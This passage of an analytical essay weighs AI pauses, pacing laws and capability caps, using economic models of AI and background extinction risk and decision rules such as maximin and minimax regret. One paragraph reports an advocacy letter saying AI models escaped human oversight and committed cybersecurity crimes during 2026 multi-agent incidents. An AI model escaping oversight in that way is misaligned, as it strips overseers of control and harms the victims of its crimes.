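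Ignoring the protection doesn't always make a company too cautious. If it also ignores most of the harm, the two errors offset each other, as they do for the company that bears a quarter of the harm. With these numbers, the requirement fails only if the company bears more than half.

It is hard to say which kind of company is more realistic. Preventing a pandemic benefits even people who never pay for it, so AI developers probably can't collect most of its value. But an AI catastrophe would also mostly harm people outside the company. Koh and Sanguanmoo focus on companies that want to go too fast, which seems to describe today's leading developers better. Even so, a company could move quickly on profitable products while neglecting work on pandemics. The model can't represent this because it treats the technology as a single quantity.

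### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI companies in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, including many prominent people, wanted developers to build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think this looks premature in hindsight. They wrote in June 2026 that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and that scaling up had taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers. They added that AI may still be some distance from warranting any policy action. Their model can support this judgment, because the best cap lets companies take small steps if those steps do little damage and teach a lot.

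But hindsight can't settle whether the letter was right in 2023, when nobody knew how the next three years would turn out. Their 2024 paper also gives a reason to be careful with this kind of evidence. When harms are rare and extreme, a run of years without a disaster makes people steadily more optimistic, and that kind of learning does the most damage in the worst case. The absence of harm so far is weak evidence about a catastrophe that would happen only once.

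The claim that no significant harm had occurred also became harder to defend within months. In September 2026 a group of advocacy organizations wrote to Senate leaders about that summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents". In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they wrote that AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybersecurity crimes. The signatories were campaigning for binding safety standards, and none of these incidents was a catastrophe, but a regulator in the model would still consider such news when setting the next cap.

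### Speed limits in practice

By then, people in the industry had begun to call for "pacing" AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take this to mean influencing when developers reach a given level of capability, which is close to a cap that rises over time. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers pacing to a pause because governments could adjust the pace depending on how well institutions are coping. He also writes that nobody yet knows how to do this.

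Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. A compulsory wait limits how often a company can take a step but not how large the step is. A 60-day wait allows about six steps a year, and progress could still speed up if each were twice as large as before. The cap in Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems instead applies to the level itself.

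A bill now in draft comes closer to that. On 19 November 2026, two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. A discussion draft followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development.

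The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, these evaluators could be as valuable as the power to set limits, because the regulator can adjust the cap only in response to what it knows. A regulator that learned nothing would have to fix the whole schedule in advance, and would keep the cap at zero in both years of the two-year example.

Neither the draft nor the theorems set the level of the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that, along with who should set it and how to enforce it, to democratic debate. A government would therefore still have to decide whether to count AI's protection against other dangers. Counting it was enough to lift the cap in the one-period example. A more immediate problem is timing, because Hashim and colleagues write that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, although the power to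 issue emergency orders would start almost at once. Because development in the model is irreversible, a cap that starts late can only hold the technology at the level it has already reached.

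## Counting AI's danger alone or every danger

Counting the other dangers that AI might remove can change both a regulator's cap on AI and the case for a pause. Economists and philosophers have published several models of how much risk from AI is worth taking. Some include only the danger from AI, while others add the risks from every other technology, or even ordinary deaths from disease and old age.

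None of the four main models uses a worst-case rule. Each either maximizes expected welfare or minimizes the total chance of catastrophe, using a single probability for each danger. Their recommendations may not hold under a worst-case rule such as maxmin expected utility, but their assumptions about which dangers exist can be used there unchanged.

### Jones's choice between growth and extinction

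Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses the narrow framing. A society decides how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year. Each year of use also carries a small chance of killing everyone, and nothing else can. If $g$ is the growth rate, $\delta$ the yearly risk and $T$ the number of years, society chooses $T$ to maximize

$$e^{-\delta T}\, u\big(c_0 e^{gT}\big)$$

The first factor is the chance of survival. The second is the value of the higher consumption that survivors enjoy from then on, on a scale where death is worth zero.

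Society does best to keep the AI running until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches $g/\delta$, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the value today is roughly 6. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, society should continue until the value reaches 10.

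How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before that value reaches 10. This takes 40 years, and by then the chance of extinction has reached 33 percent, a risk that a planner with log utility would accept.

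Economists use a coefficient of risk aversion to measure how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. The coefficient is 1 for log utility. At 2 or more, welfare stays below a fixed limit however much consumption grows, and the planner becomes much more careful.

| Risk aversion | Consumption at the end | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
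| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the planner shuts the AI down immediately in all three cases. Jones made up both figures to illustrate the trade-off, so the table isn't an estimate of how much risk real AI would justify.

Even the most cautious planner in the table takes a 2 percent chance of extinction. Maximin would never allow that, because in Jones's model a society without AI is sure to survive, so any use of AI makes the worst possible outcome worse. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec, 2025) also weighs AI's economic benefits against the danger from AI itself, and calls for stronger safeguards.

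### Adding a background hazard to Jones's model

In a second version of the model, the risk comes all at once when society adopts AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. If AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year and risk aversion is 2, the limit is 4.9 percent. Infinite consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1 percent, because welfare has a ceiling.

Longer lives make a much bigger difference. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the limit rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, so its value doesn't shrink as people get richer.

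Jones doesn't use a wide framing, but this result shows what would happen under one. In the model, a 1 percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the deaths of 1 percent of the population. Adding a background hazard to the death rate therefore accounts for other extinction risks. The next table does this with Jones's formula, keeping risk aversion at 2, growth with AI at 10 percent and ordinary mortality at 1 percent. All figures except those in the first row are new.

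| Background hazard per year | Highest acceptable AI risk if AI ends the hazard | Highest acceptable AI risk if the hazard continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.5% | 25% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 38% | 5.5% |

If AI would end some other danger that has only a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone each year, the acceptable risk from AI nearly doubles. If AI would leave the other danger in place, even a danger ten times as large barely changes the acceptable risk. So an argument for building AI that cites other dangers must also show that AI could stop them.

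Jones points out that many people consider a 10 percent chance of extinction worse than the deaths of 10 percent of the population. That is a reason to lower the 29 percent limit, which trades extinction against longer lives. It is a weaker reason to lower the limits in the table, because in those cases AI removes another risk of extinction.

Giving future generations more weight, through a much lower discount rate, can lower or raise the limit. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't reduce mortality, the limit falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because more is at stake if humanity ends. If AI also halves mortality, the limit rises from 30 to 91 percent. People who care about the distant future could therefore favor either pausing or proceeding, depending on which dangers they expect AI to reduce.

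### Why faster growth can lower total risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) doubt that there is usually a trade-off between progress and survival. They count the risk from all technology and ask how the pace of progress affects the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

In their simplest model, the hazard $\delta$ depends on the current level of technology, $A$. They call this state risk, because the danger comes from being in a certain state, such as having nuclear weapons, and builds up for as long as the state lasts. Total risk is the hazard added up over all future time. The same total can be added up over levels of technology:

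$$X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

Here $\dot A$ is the speed at which technology passes through level $A$, and the chance of surviving forever is $e^{-X}$. Doubling the speed halves the time civilization spends at each level, which halves the risk it runs there.

If the hazard eventually falls fast enough, total risk is finite and faster progress reduces it. If the hazard never falls toward zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen, and temporarily speeding up progress doesn't change that. Stopping progress permanently is the worst choice, because the present hazard then continues forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions one of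 them would presumably go wrong.

This doesn't explain why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner attribute the fall to rising wealth. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more, so they give up more to protect it. The hazard rises at first, while safety seems too expensive, and later declines. In their model, that decline gives civilization a chance of lasting only if risk aversion is above 1. This assumption, which also makes Jones's planner wary of AI, leads their planner to spend enough on safety to survive.

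The gain from speed can be quite small. One simulation assumes 2 percent growth and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year today, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. In it, civilization has about a 65 percent chance of lasting, and jumping ten years ahead at once raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

### When faster growth doesn't help

Faster growth can increase total risk if protection doesn't speed up too. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety tools improve on a fixed schedule, and the hazard in year $t$ is the level of other technology divided by $(1+t)^2$. If technology grows like the square root of $1+t$, total risk is 2 and the chance of lasting survival is about 14 percent. If it grows like $(1+t)^{1.5}$, total risk is infinite and the chance of lasting survival is zero. Accelerating AI might resemble this case if vaccines and treaties were developed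 no faster than before.

The danger may also come from developing a technology rather than having it, which is called transition risk or step risk. If each new experiment has a fixed chance of destroying the world, running the same experiments sooner changes the date of a disaster but not its probability. Only giving up some experiments would make people safer. Jones's model of AI has this structure.

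Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalize this by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power $\zeta$. With policy fixed, faster progress lowers total risk if $\zeta$ is below 1, has no effect if it equals 1, and raises total risk if it is above 1. When governments respond well, this threshold is higher, because they spend more on safety while progress is faster. But if transition risk is the only danger, stopping altogether is always safest.

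They also assume that policy is optimal, and accept that a bad enough policy failure could reverse their conclusion. An objection to an earlier version, posted in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is that rival states may build dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. This seems a serious problem for applying the model to AI, where companies and governments often give competition as their reason for moving quickly.

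In a newer version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticize earlier work for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. They conclude that the least risky growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026) interprets the new version as refuting much of the case for a technological pause.

That goes too far, because even if the safest growth rate is above zero, which rules out permanent stagnation, it could still be lower than today's rate. That rate is also for technology as a whole. A pause on AI would leave medicine, energy and most other research running, though without whatever help more advanced AI could have given them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in the 2024 version that they aren't arguing against regulating risky technologies, and they support measures that target specific risks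 and do little harm to progress in general.

### What a year's delay gains and costs

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) applies the distinction between state and transition risk to superintelligence. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but it exposes people to other dangers for longer. Delay is worthwhile as long as a year of safety research removes more risk than the other dangers add in that year.

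McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research lowers this by about one percentage point. He takes his estimates of other dangers from *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics together add about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year, roughly 300 times less than a year of research removes. If these were the only other dangers, McAleese thinks, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without adding much risk.

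New technologies are a bigger worry. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made risks, and 1 in 50 from other human-made dangers. McAleese combines these into about 8 percent, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. Spread evenly over the century, they add around 0.08 percentage points a year, only a twelfth of what McAleese expects a year of research to remove.

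So counting every danger doesn't automatically favour building AI sooner. On McAleese's figures, another year of delay probably still makes people safer, though he doubts that centuries of delay would, because safety research is likely to bring smaller gains over time. He calls his estimates very uncertain. If each year of research cut the risk from AI by only 0.05 percentage points, going ahead would be safer given the same background dangers.

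He also considers slowing the other dangerous technologies along with AI, while speeding up protective ones. If governments could manage this, they could delay superintelligence without the extra exposure to other dangers. This would take more international coordination than a pause on AI alone, since laboratories in many fields would have to take part.

### Bostrom on the risks of not building AI

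Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that no option is safe. He writes that "the baseline is not safe", because about 170,000 people die every day and civilization faces some continuing danger of extinction. He rejects the common comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette and compares it instead to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

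He considers only the interests of people now alive, and maximizes their expected years of life. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. If it goes well, it could cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which works out at about 1,400 years. Launching now gives people a longer expected life if the chance $x$ that it kills everyone satisfies

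$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

This allows any risk below about 97 percent. If people would live only 60 more years with successful AI, the limit falls to 33 percent.

Waiting can still be better than launching now, because safety research lowers the risk. Let $p_0$ be the risk today and $r$ the rate at which research reduces it. Let $m_0 = 1/40$ and $m_1 = 1/1400$ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best delay is

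$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the fraction is 1 or less. Suppose that the initial risk is 50 percent. If research removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives no delay at all, because waiting achieves too little. If it removes 10 percent a year, the best delay is about nine years. At 90 percent a year it is less than two years, because most of the work is soon finished.

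These delays are short mainly because ordinary mortality is high. A death rate of 2.5 percent a year is far above most estimates of the yearly chance of human extinction, so Bostrom's case for speed would be much weaker if only extinction counted.

In a more detailed model, Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after the first highly capable systems exist, when researchers can study those systems directly. He therefore suggests moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. He also thinks the world could become more dangerous around that time, if less advanced AI spreads the ability to make bioweapons or makes a major war more likely. That would make a late pause more dangerous.

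Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit the idea of pausing, or push the work into military programs and less careful countries. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He doesn't use maximin, which he criticized in earlier work.

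### The same choice under maxmin expected utility

None of these authors asks what happens when the probabilities are in dispute. The following example covers that case, using invented numbers. A government has to choose between building advanced AI now and building it after a ten-year pause. It cares only about whether humanity survives the next ten years and the launch of AI, so the expected value of each policy is the probability of survival. It consults several forecasters and uses maxmin expected utility.

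The forecasters put the risk from AI at no more than 20 percent if developers build it now and no more than 15 percent if they build it after the pause. If AI is the only danger, the probability of survival is at least 80 percent without the pause and at least 85 percent with it, so the worst-case rule favours the pause.

Now the government admits a background hazard of up to 1 percent a year, which successful AI would end immediately. The worst case for proceeding is still 80 percent. A pause leaves people exposed for ten years before they face the risk from AI, so its worst case falls to

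$$0.85 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.77$$

and the rule favours proceeding. The switch happens where $0.85 \times (1-h)^{10} = 0.80$, which gives a hazard $h$ of about 0.6 percent a year.

But AI might not end the hazard. It could remain under human control and still fail to prevent a nuclear war. If the government admits a forecaster who believes this, the worst case for proceeding has to include ten years of background hazard too:

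$$0.80 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 0.72$$

The figure for pausing stays at 77 percent, so the rule favours the pause again.

| What the government admits | Worst-case survival if it proceeds | Worst-case survival if it pauses | The rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger from AI alone | 80% | 85% | Pausing |
| Also a background hazard of up to 1% a year, which successful AI would end | 80% | 77% | Proceeding |
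| Also the possibility that AI would not end the hazard | 72% | 77% | Pausing |

In the last row, a larger hazard wouldn't help the case for proceeding, because it would lower both figures by the same proportion. Supporters of proceeding have to dispute the forecaster's view of what AI can do. If every forecaster gave successful AI at least a 59 percent chance of ending the hazard, proceeding would come out ahead. Most people might well put the chance that high. Someone who put it at 80 percent and accepted the other figures would estimate the probability of survival at 78 percent with proceeding and 77 percent with pausing. But under maxmin expected utility, one sufficiently sceptical forecaster is enough to make pausing the choice, even if most people's estimates favour proceeding.

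The required chance also depends on how far ahead the government looks. Over a century it drops to about 37 percent, and over longer periods it approaches zero. A hazard that never ends will eventually destroy civilization, so in the very long run people survive only if AI stops it. Permanent stagnation is fatal in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model for the same reason. A government that looks ten years ahead and one that looks a thousand years ahead can therefore disagree about a pause even if they accept the same forecasts.

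### How much safety the pause buys

The switch at 0.6 percent a year assumes that a ten-year pause lowers the risk from AI by five percentage points. If the pause lowered it by ten points, which is McAleese's rate of one point a year, the hazard would have to reach about 1.2 percent a year before the rule favoured proceeding. If the pause lowered it by only one point, a hazard of about 0.12 percent a year would be enough. Both figures assume that successful AI would end the hazard.

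Doubts about safety research also affect the comparison that counts only AI's danger. Suppose one admitted forecaster thinks AI would carry a 20 percent risk with or without a pause. The worst case under either policy is then an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the two policies tie. Any background hazard that AI was sure to end, however small, would break the tie in favour of proceeding.

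Some researchers expect much more from a short delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* looks for safety guarantees that hold for every level of research productivity the regulator can't rule out, so it is closer to worst-case reasoning than the other models. The only catastrophe it counts is losing control of AI. In its main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of this. A lab that first puts all its computing power into safety research, and then catches up using a smaller share of a growing supply, can cut the risk to 8 percent and finish at most a year late.

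A background hazard of 1 percent would offset only about one point of that gain, so the choice between a narrow and a wide framing hardly matters for such a delay. But the result depends on safety research being productive enough. In the scenario, the risk has to halve almost six times to stay within the limit, and each halving takes about three months even with all computing power devoted to safety. Nobody has measured whether real research reduces risk that quickly.

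### Estimates of the background hazard

Natural risks are the best understood part of the hazard, because humans have a long record of surviving them. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) reason that a species that has lasted at least 200,000 years can't have faced a high yearly risk, so the chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. Using the longer record of the whole genus *Homo*, they think it is probably below 1 in 870,000. One researcher cautions in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's (2025) review, *Extinction of the human species*, that modern societies may be fragile in ways that early humans were not.

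Dangers that people create themselves have no comparable record. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider it unlikely that nuclear war would cause extinction directly, and find a direct path from environmental damage to extinction implausible. They suggest that technologies nobody has developed yet may be the greatest direct threat, which is also the hardest to quantify. Experts disagree widely even about engineered diseases. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for this century is at the high end, while other researchers whom ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite call extinction from this cause extremely unlikely.

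Surveys give figures in between. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave median estimates of 2 percent for extinction through an engineered pandemic by 2100 and 0.05 percent for a natural one. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, cite a survey of 80 specialists whose median estimate for extinction this century was 6 percent. Their own surveys of the public found medians of 5 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China. These answers cover all causes, including AI, so adding them to a separate estimate of AI risk would count AI twice.

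The highest figure comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in *muddling along is more likely than dystopia*. He gave a more than 50 percent chance that "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century if AI never arrives. The table converts these estimates to yearly rates by spreading each one evenly over its period.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Approximate yearly rate |
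|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Natural extinction | Below 0.00012% |
| Ord, as used by McAleese | Natural disasters and pandemics, nuclear war, environmental damage | 0.003% |
| 2008 conference survey | Extinction from engineered pandemics | 0.02% |
| Ord, as used by McAleese | New technologies other than AI | 0.08% |
| Specialists cited by Coleman and colleagues | Extinction from all causes, including AI | 0.08% |
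| Stern, as used by Trammell and Aschenbrenner | All human-made existential risk | 0.1% |
| Chinese public, in Coleman and colleagues | Extinction from all causes, including AI | 0.2% |
| Alexander | Extinction or steep decline without AI | 0.7% |

The highest rate is about 6,000 times the lowest, partly because the estimates cover different things. Only Alexander's is above 0.6 percent, the point at which proceeding starts to have the better worst case in the invented example. His estimate includes economic decline as well as extinction. At Stern's 0.1 percent, the worst-case chance of survival would be 84 percent for pausing and 80 percent for proceeding.

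But a government that includes Alexander's estimate among the possibilities it considers has to use it in the worst case for pausing. If it considers just the lower estimates, counting every danger changes the recommendation only for pauses that add very little safety.

Most of these figures also leave out disasters that destroy civilization without killing everyone. One study in the review by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, though other modellers expect less severe effects. Counting such disasters would raise the background hazard, perhaps by a lot. To be consistent, a government would then also have to count AI disasters that leave survivors, which would raise the AI risk being compared with that hazard.

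## When extinction is possible whatever is done

Nobody puts the background hazard of extinction at exactly zero, so people could die out whether or not anyone builds more advanced AI. Maximin therefore ranks pausing and proceeding equally, because the worst outcome of each is extinction. Nick Bostrom made the general point in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he wrote that maximin implies we should all start "partying as if there were no tomorrow".

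Nothing anyone does can completely rule out extinction in the near future. Bostrom's example is a vacuum phase transition, a change in the nature of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. One could have started in a remote galaxy a billion years ago. So the worst outcome of every action is that the world ends soon afterwards. In that outcome, actions differ only in what people get out of the time left, and maximin recommends whichever gives them the most. It therefore favours a party over training doctors or stockpiling vaccines, because their benefits come later.

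The four-scenario table gives every extinction a value of 0, however well people lived beforehand, so the options tie and the rule doesn't recommend a party. Counting the final weeks would break the tie, probably in favour of a pause, because data centres take years to pay off and not building them would leave people more money to enjoy before the end. That reason has nothing to do with the danger of AI, and it counts equally against spending money on making AI safe. Taken literally, the argument doesn't support a party either, because extinction could come before the party starts.

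Bostrom proposed an alternative rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential disaster. Unlike maximin, it requires probabilities. If a value of 50 counts as avoiding disaster, both policies avoid it in scenario 1 and neither does in scenario 4. The choice then depends only on whether an escaped AI (scenario 2) is more likely than a pandemic that only AI would stop (scenario 3). Of the four forecasters in the earlier example, A, B and D would pause and C would proceed.

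Under Maxipok, it makes no difference that a pause gives up 40 points if AI is safe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the rule on related grounds. It argues that many projects rival reducing existential risk in expected value, even for people who care mainly about the long-term future.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

Bostrom's argument assumes that nothing is worse than dying out soon. A future in which billions of people live in permanent misery might well be worse, and if it could happen under only one of the policies, maximin again gives a clear answer, which is to choose the other policy.

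Suppose that an AI that escapes control keeps people alive and makes them suffer, in a world worth −50. Maximin then favours the pause. But a critic can add an equally bad fifth scenario, in which a tyranny takes over the machinery for enforcing the pause and rules the world permanently. Pausing is worth −50 there, and proceeding is worth 70. A binding pause on AI might need powers similar to those that Bostrom described in *Existential Risks* for regulating a dangerous kind of nanotechnology. He thought that temporary limits on its use would need thorough monitoring and, as a last resort, force against countries that refused to join. He also noted that dictatorships could use surveillance.

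| What the table includes | Worst outcome of proceeding | Worst outcome of pausing | Maximin favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four scenarios | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| The same, but escaped AI causes lasting misery | −50 | 0 | Pausing |
| The original four, plus tyranny during a pause | 0 | −50 | Proceeding |
| Both changes | −50 | −50 | Neither |

With both changes, the policies tie again, this time at an outcome worse than extinction, and breaking the tie means judging whether a cruel machine or a cruel government would be worse. Both dangers could also arise under either policy. A dictator with advanced AI might be harder to overthrow than one without it, and a hostile AI could still appear after a pause ends.

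Maximin can also favour extinction, because extinction has the better worst case if a future worse than extinction remains possible for as long as people exist. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that even mild risk aversion, combined with the values of people who want to secure a vast future, might favour bringing extinction forward. Few people would accept that conclusion, which is a reason to doubt a rule that leads to it. Most would rather make the miserable futures less likely, but under maximin that makes no difference unless it rules them out entirely.

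### Leximin

If extinction is the worst possible outcome of every policy, people who want to avoid probabilities need a rule other than maximin to compare the policies. Leximin makes the smallest change to maximin. It compares two policies by their worst outcomes, then by their second-worst, and so on until they differ.

| | Scenario 1: safe AI | Scenario 2: AI escapes | Scenario 3: pandemic | Scenario 4: unavoidable catastrophe | From worst to best |
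|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0, 0, 90, 100 |
| Pause | 60 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 50, 60 |

The lists first differ in third place, where proceeding has 90 and pausing has 50. Leximin therefore favours proceeding.

But this depends on how many columns scenario 2 takes up. Suppose someone divides it into escape by an American AI and escape by a Chinese one, with the same values in each. The lists become 0, 0, 0, 90, 100 for proceeding and 0, 0, 50, 50, 60 for pausing, and leximin switches to pausing. Dividing scenario 3 in two as well switches it back to proceeding. When both policies can end in extinction, leximin favours the one with fewer columns that do, and anyone can change that number by describing one danger in more detail than another.

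Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, shows how silly this dependence can be. An investor who gives every economic scenario equal weight splits one of them according to whether there is life on Mars. The split changes which stock looks best, and learning that Mars is lifeless changes it back. Leximin has the same flaw in the AI table, where splitting "AI escapes" by whether there is life on Mars would have the same effect as splitting it into American and Chinese versions.

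One possible repair is to merge identical columns before comparing the lists. But if pausing were worth 50 in the American version and 49 in the Chinese one, the columns would no longer be identical, and pausing would win again. Another repair is to delete repeated values from each policy's list. That leaves 0, 90, 100 against 0, 50, 60, which favours proceeding however often anyone divides scenario 2. But this version can prefer a policy that is never better than its rival. It ranks a policy worth 0, 0 and 90 above one worth 0, 50 and 90, because deleting the repeated zero makes the first policy's next-worst outcome 90, while the second's is 50.

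### Minimax regret

Dominitz and Manski trace minimax regret to a 1951 book review in which Savage criticized Wald's pessimism. Neither splitting scenarios nor including the unavoidable catastrophe affects minimax regret. In the four-scenario table, the rule favours proceeding, which has a largest regret of 50, compared with 90 for pausing. Without scenario 3, it favours pausing.

People therefore still have to agree on whether the pandemic belongs in the table and how bad it would be without AI. If vaccines and quarantines could keep the value of a paused world above 40 during the pandemic, the largest regret of pausing would fall below 50 and the rule would favor pausing.

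When both dangers are fatal, the maximum regret of each policy is the value of the world that the other policy could have saved. Proceeding has a maximum regret of 50, the value of the world if a pause saved it from AI. Pausing has a maximum regret of 90, the value of the world if AI saved it from a plague. Minimax regret therefore favours proceeding, because it could save the better world, even if pausing is more likely to prevent extinction. If the paused world could later build safe AI and reach a value of 95, the rule would favour pausing.

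Outcomes worse than extinction also affect which option this rule selects. If escaped AI causes misery valued at −50, the largest regret of proceeding rises to 100 and the rule selects pausing. Adding the tyranny raises the largest regret of pausing to 120, and the rule selects proceeding again.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* uses minimax regret to divide an AI lab's computing power, and considers 13 scenarios for how safety research works and how long the danger lasts. In one scenario, the danger continues after AI reaches its highest level, and the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 99.98 percent. In the paper's main case, the chosen rule gives 14.5 percent of computing power to safety research and lowers that chance only to 99.25 percent. No other rule on the paper's list does better in this scenario within the same limits, so the chosen rule has zero regret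 there and the scenario does not affect the choice.

The largest regret, 5.9 percentage points, occurs in a case where the risk is much lower, about 36 percent, and safety research also speeds up AI development. Safety research then causes less delay, so a regulator who had known this could have chosen more of it.

This case isn't quite hopeless, although it seems sensible to ignore cases that are. Lowering the probability of extinction from 99.98 to 99.25 percent is a change of less than one percentage point, but it raises the chance of survival from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 130. According to the paper, measuring regret in accumulated hazard instead of probability could change the ranking of rules in cases like this.

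Its companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, excludes the hopeless cases instead. It is about when a regulator can promise to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling without delaying any milestone by more than a year. No one could keep that promise if safety research were useless, so the regulator first has to rule out research productivity below some minimum. In the paper's scenario, this minimum is at least 57 percent of the value the paper fits to forecasters' judgments. There is good reason to trust the promise only if the regulator has good evidence for excluding lower values.

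### The Hurwicz rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed mixing each action's worst and best outcomes:

$$H(a) = \alpha \min_{s} u(a,s) + (1-\alpha)\max_{s} u(a,s)$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the pessimism index. At 1 the rule is maximin, and at 0 it depends only on the best outcome. A cautious person can choose a high index and still give some weight to what AI might achieve. In the two-scenario table, proceeding scores $100(1-\alpha)$ and pausing scores $60-10\alpha$, so pausing scores higher if $\alpha$ is above 4/9.

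When extinction is possible under both policies, the index no longer affects the choice. With all four scenarios included, proceeding scores $100(1-\alpha)$ and pausing scores $60(1-\alpha)$, so proceeding scores higher at every index below 1. Someone who gives the worst outcome 99 percent of the weight makes the same choice as someone who ignores it.

The unavoidable catastrophe can cause this on its own. With an index of 0.8 and only scenarios 1 and 2, pausing scores 52 and proceeding scores 20. Adding scenario 4 lowers the score for pausing to 12 and leaves proceeding at 20, so a cautious person who follows the rule would now proceed, even though neither policy can influence the added disaster.

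Adding a scenario can change the best outcome as easily as the worst. If someone added one in which a pause gives people time to plan a much better future, worth 120 compared with 100 for proceeding, the pause would win at every index below 1.

Denœux describes four axioms from Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow that, with some technical assumptions, imply that only an action's best and worst outcomes can matter. Denœux considers this theorem a strong argument for Hurwicz's rule. Leximin fails the axiom about duplicate scenarios, and minimax regret fails the one about adding options. According to *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012), the result holds even if each action is just a set of outcomes, with no scenarios behind them. But the rule ignores everything between the extremes, so raising the value of pausing in scenario 2 of the four-scenario table from 50 to 60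 would not improve pausing's score.

Ordered weighted averages, which Denœux also covers, avoid this by giving a weight to each place in the list from best to worst. None of them can favour pausing in the four-scenario table, because the list for proceeding is at least as good in every place. That stops being true when someone splits scenario 2.

| Scenarios included | Leximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz rule with an index of 0.8 |
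|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| 1, 2 and 4 | Pause | Pause | Proceed |
| All four | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed |
| All four, with scenario 2 split in two | Pause | Proceed | Proceed |

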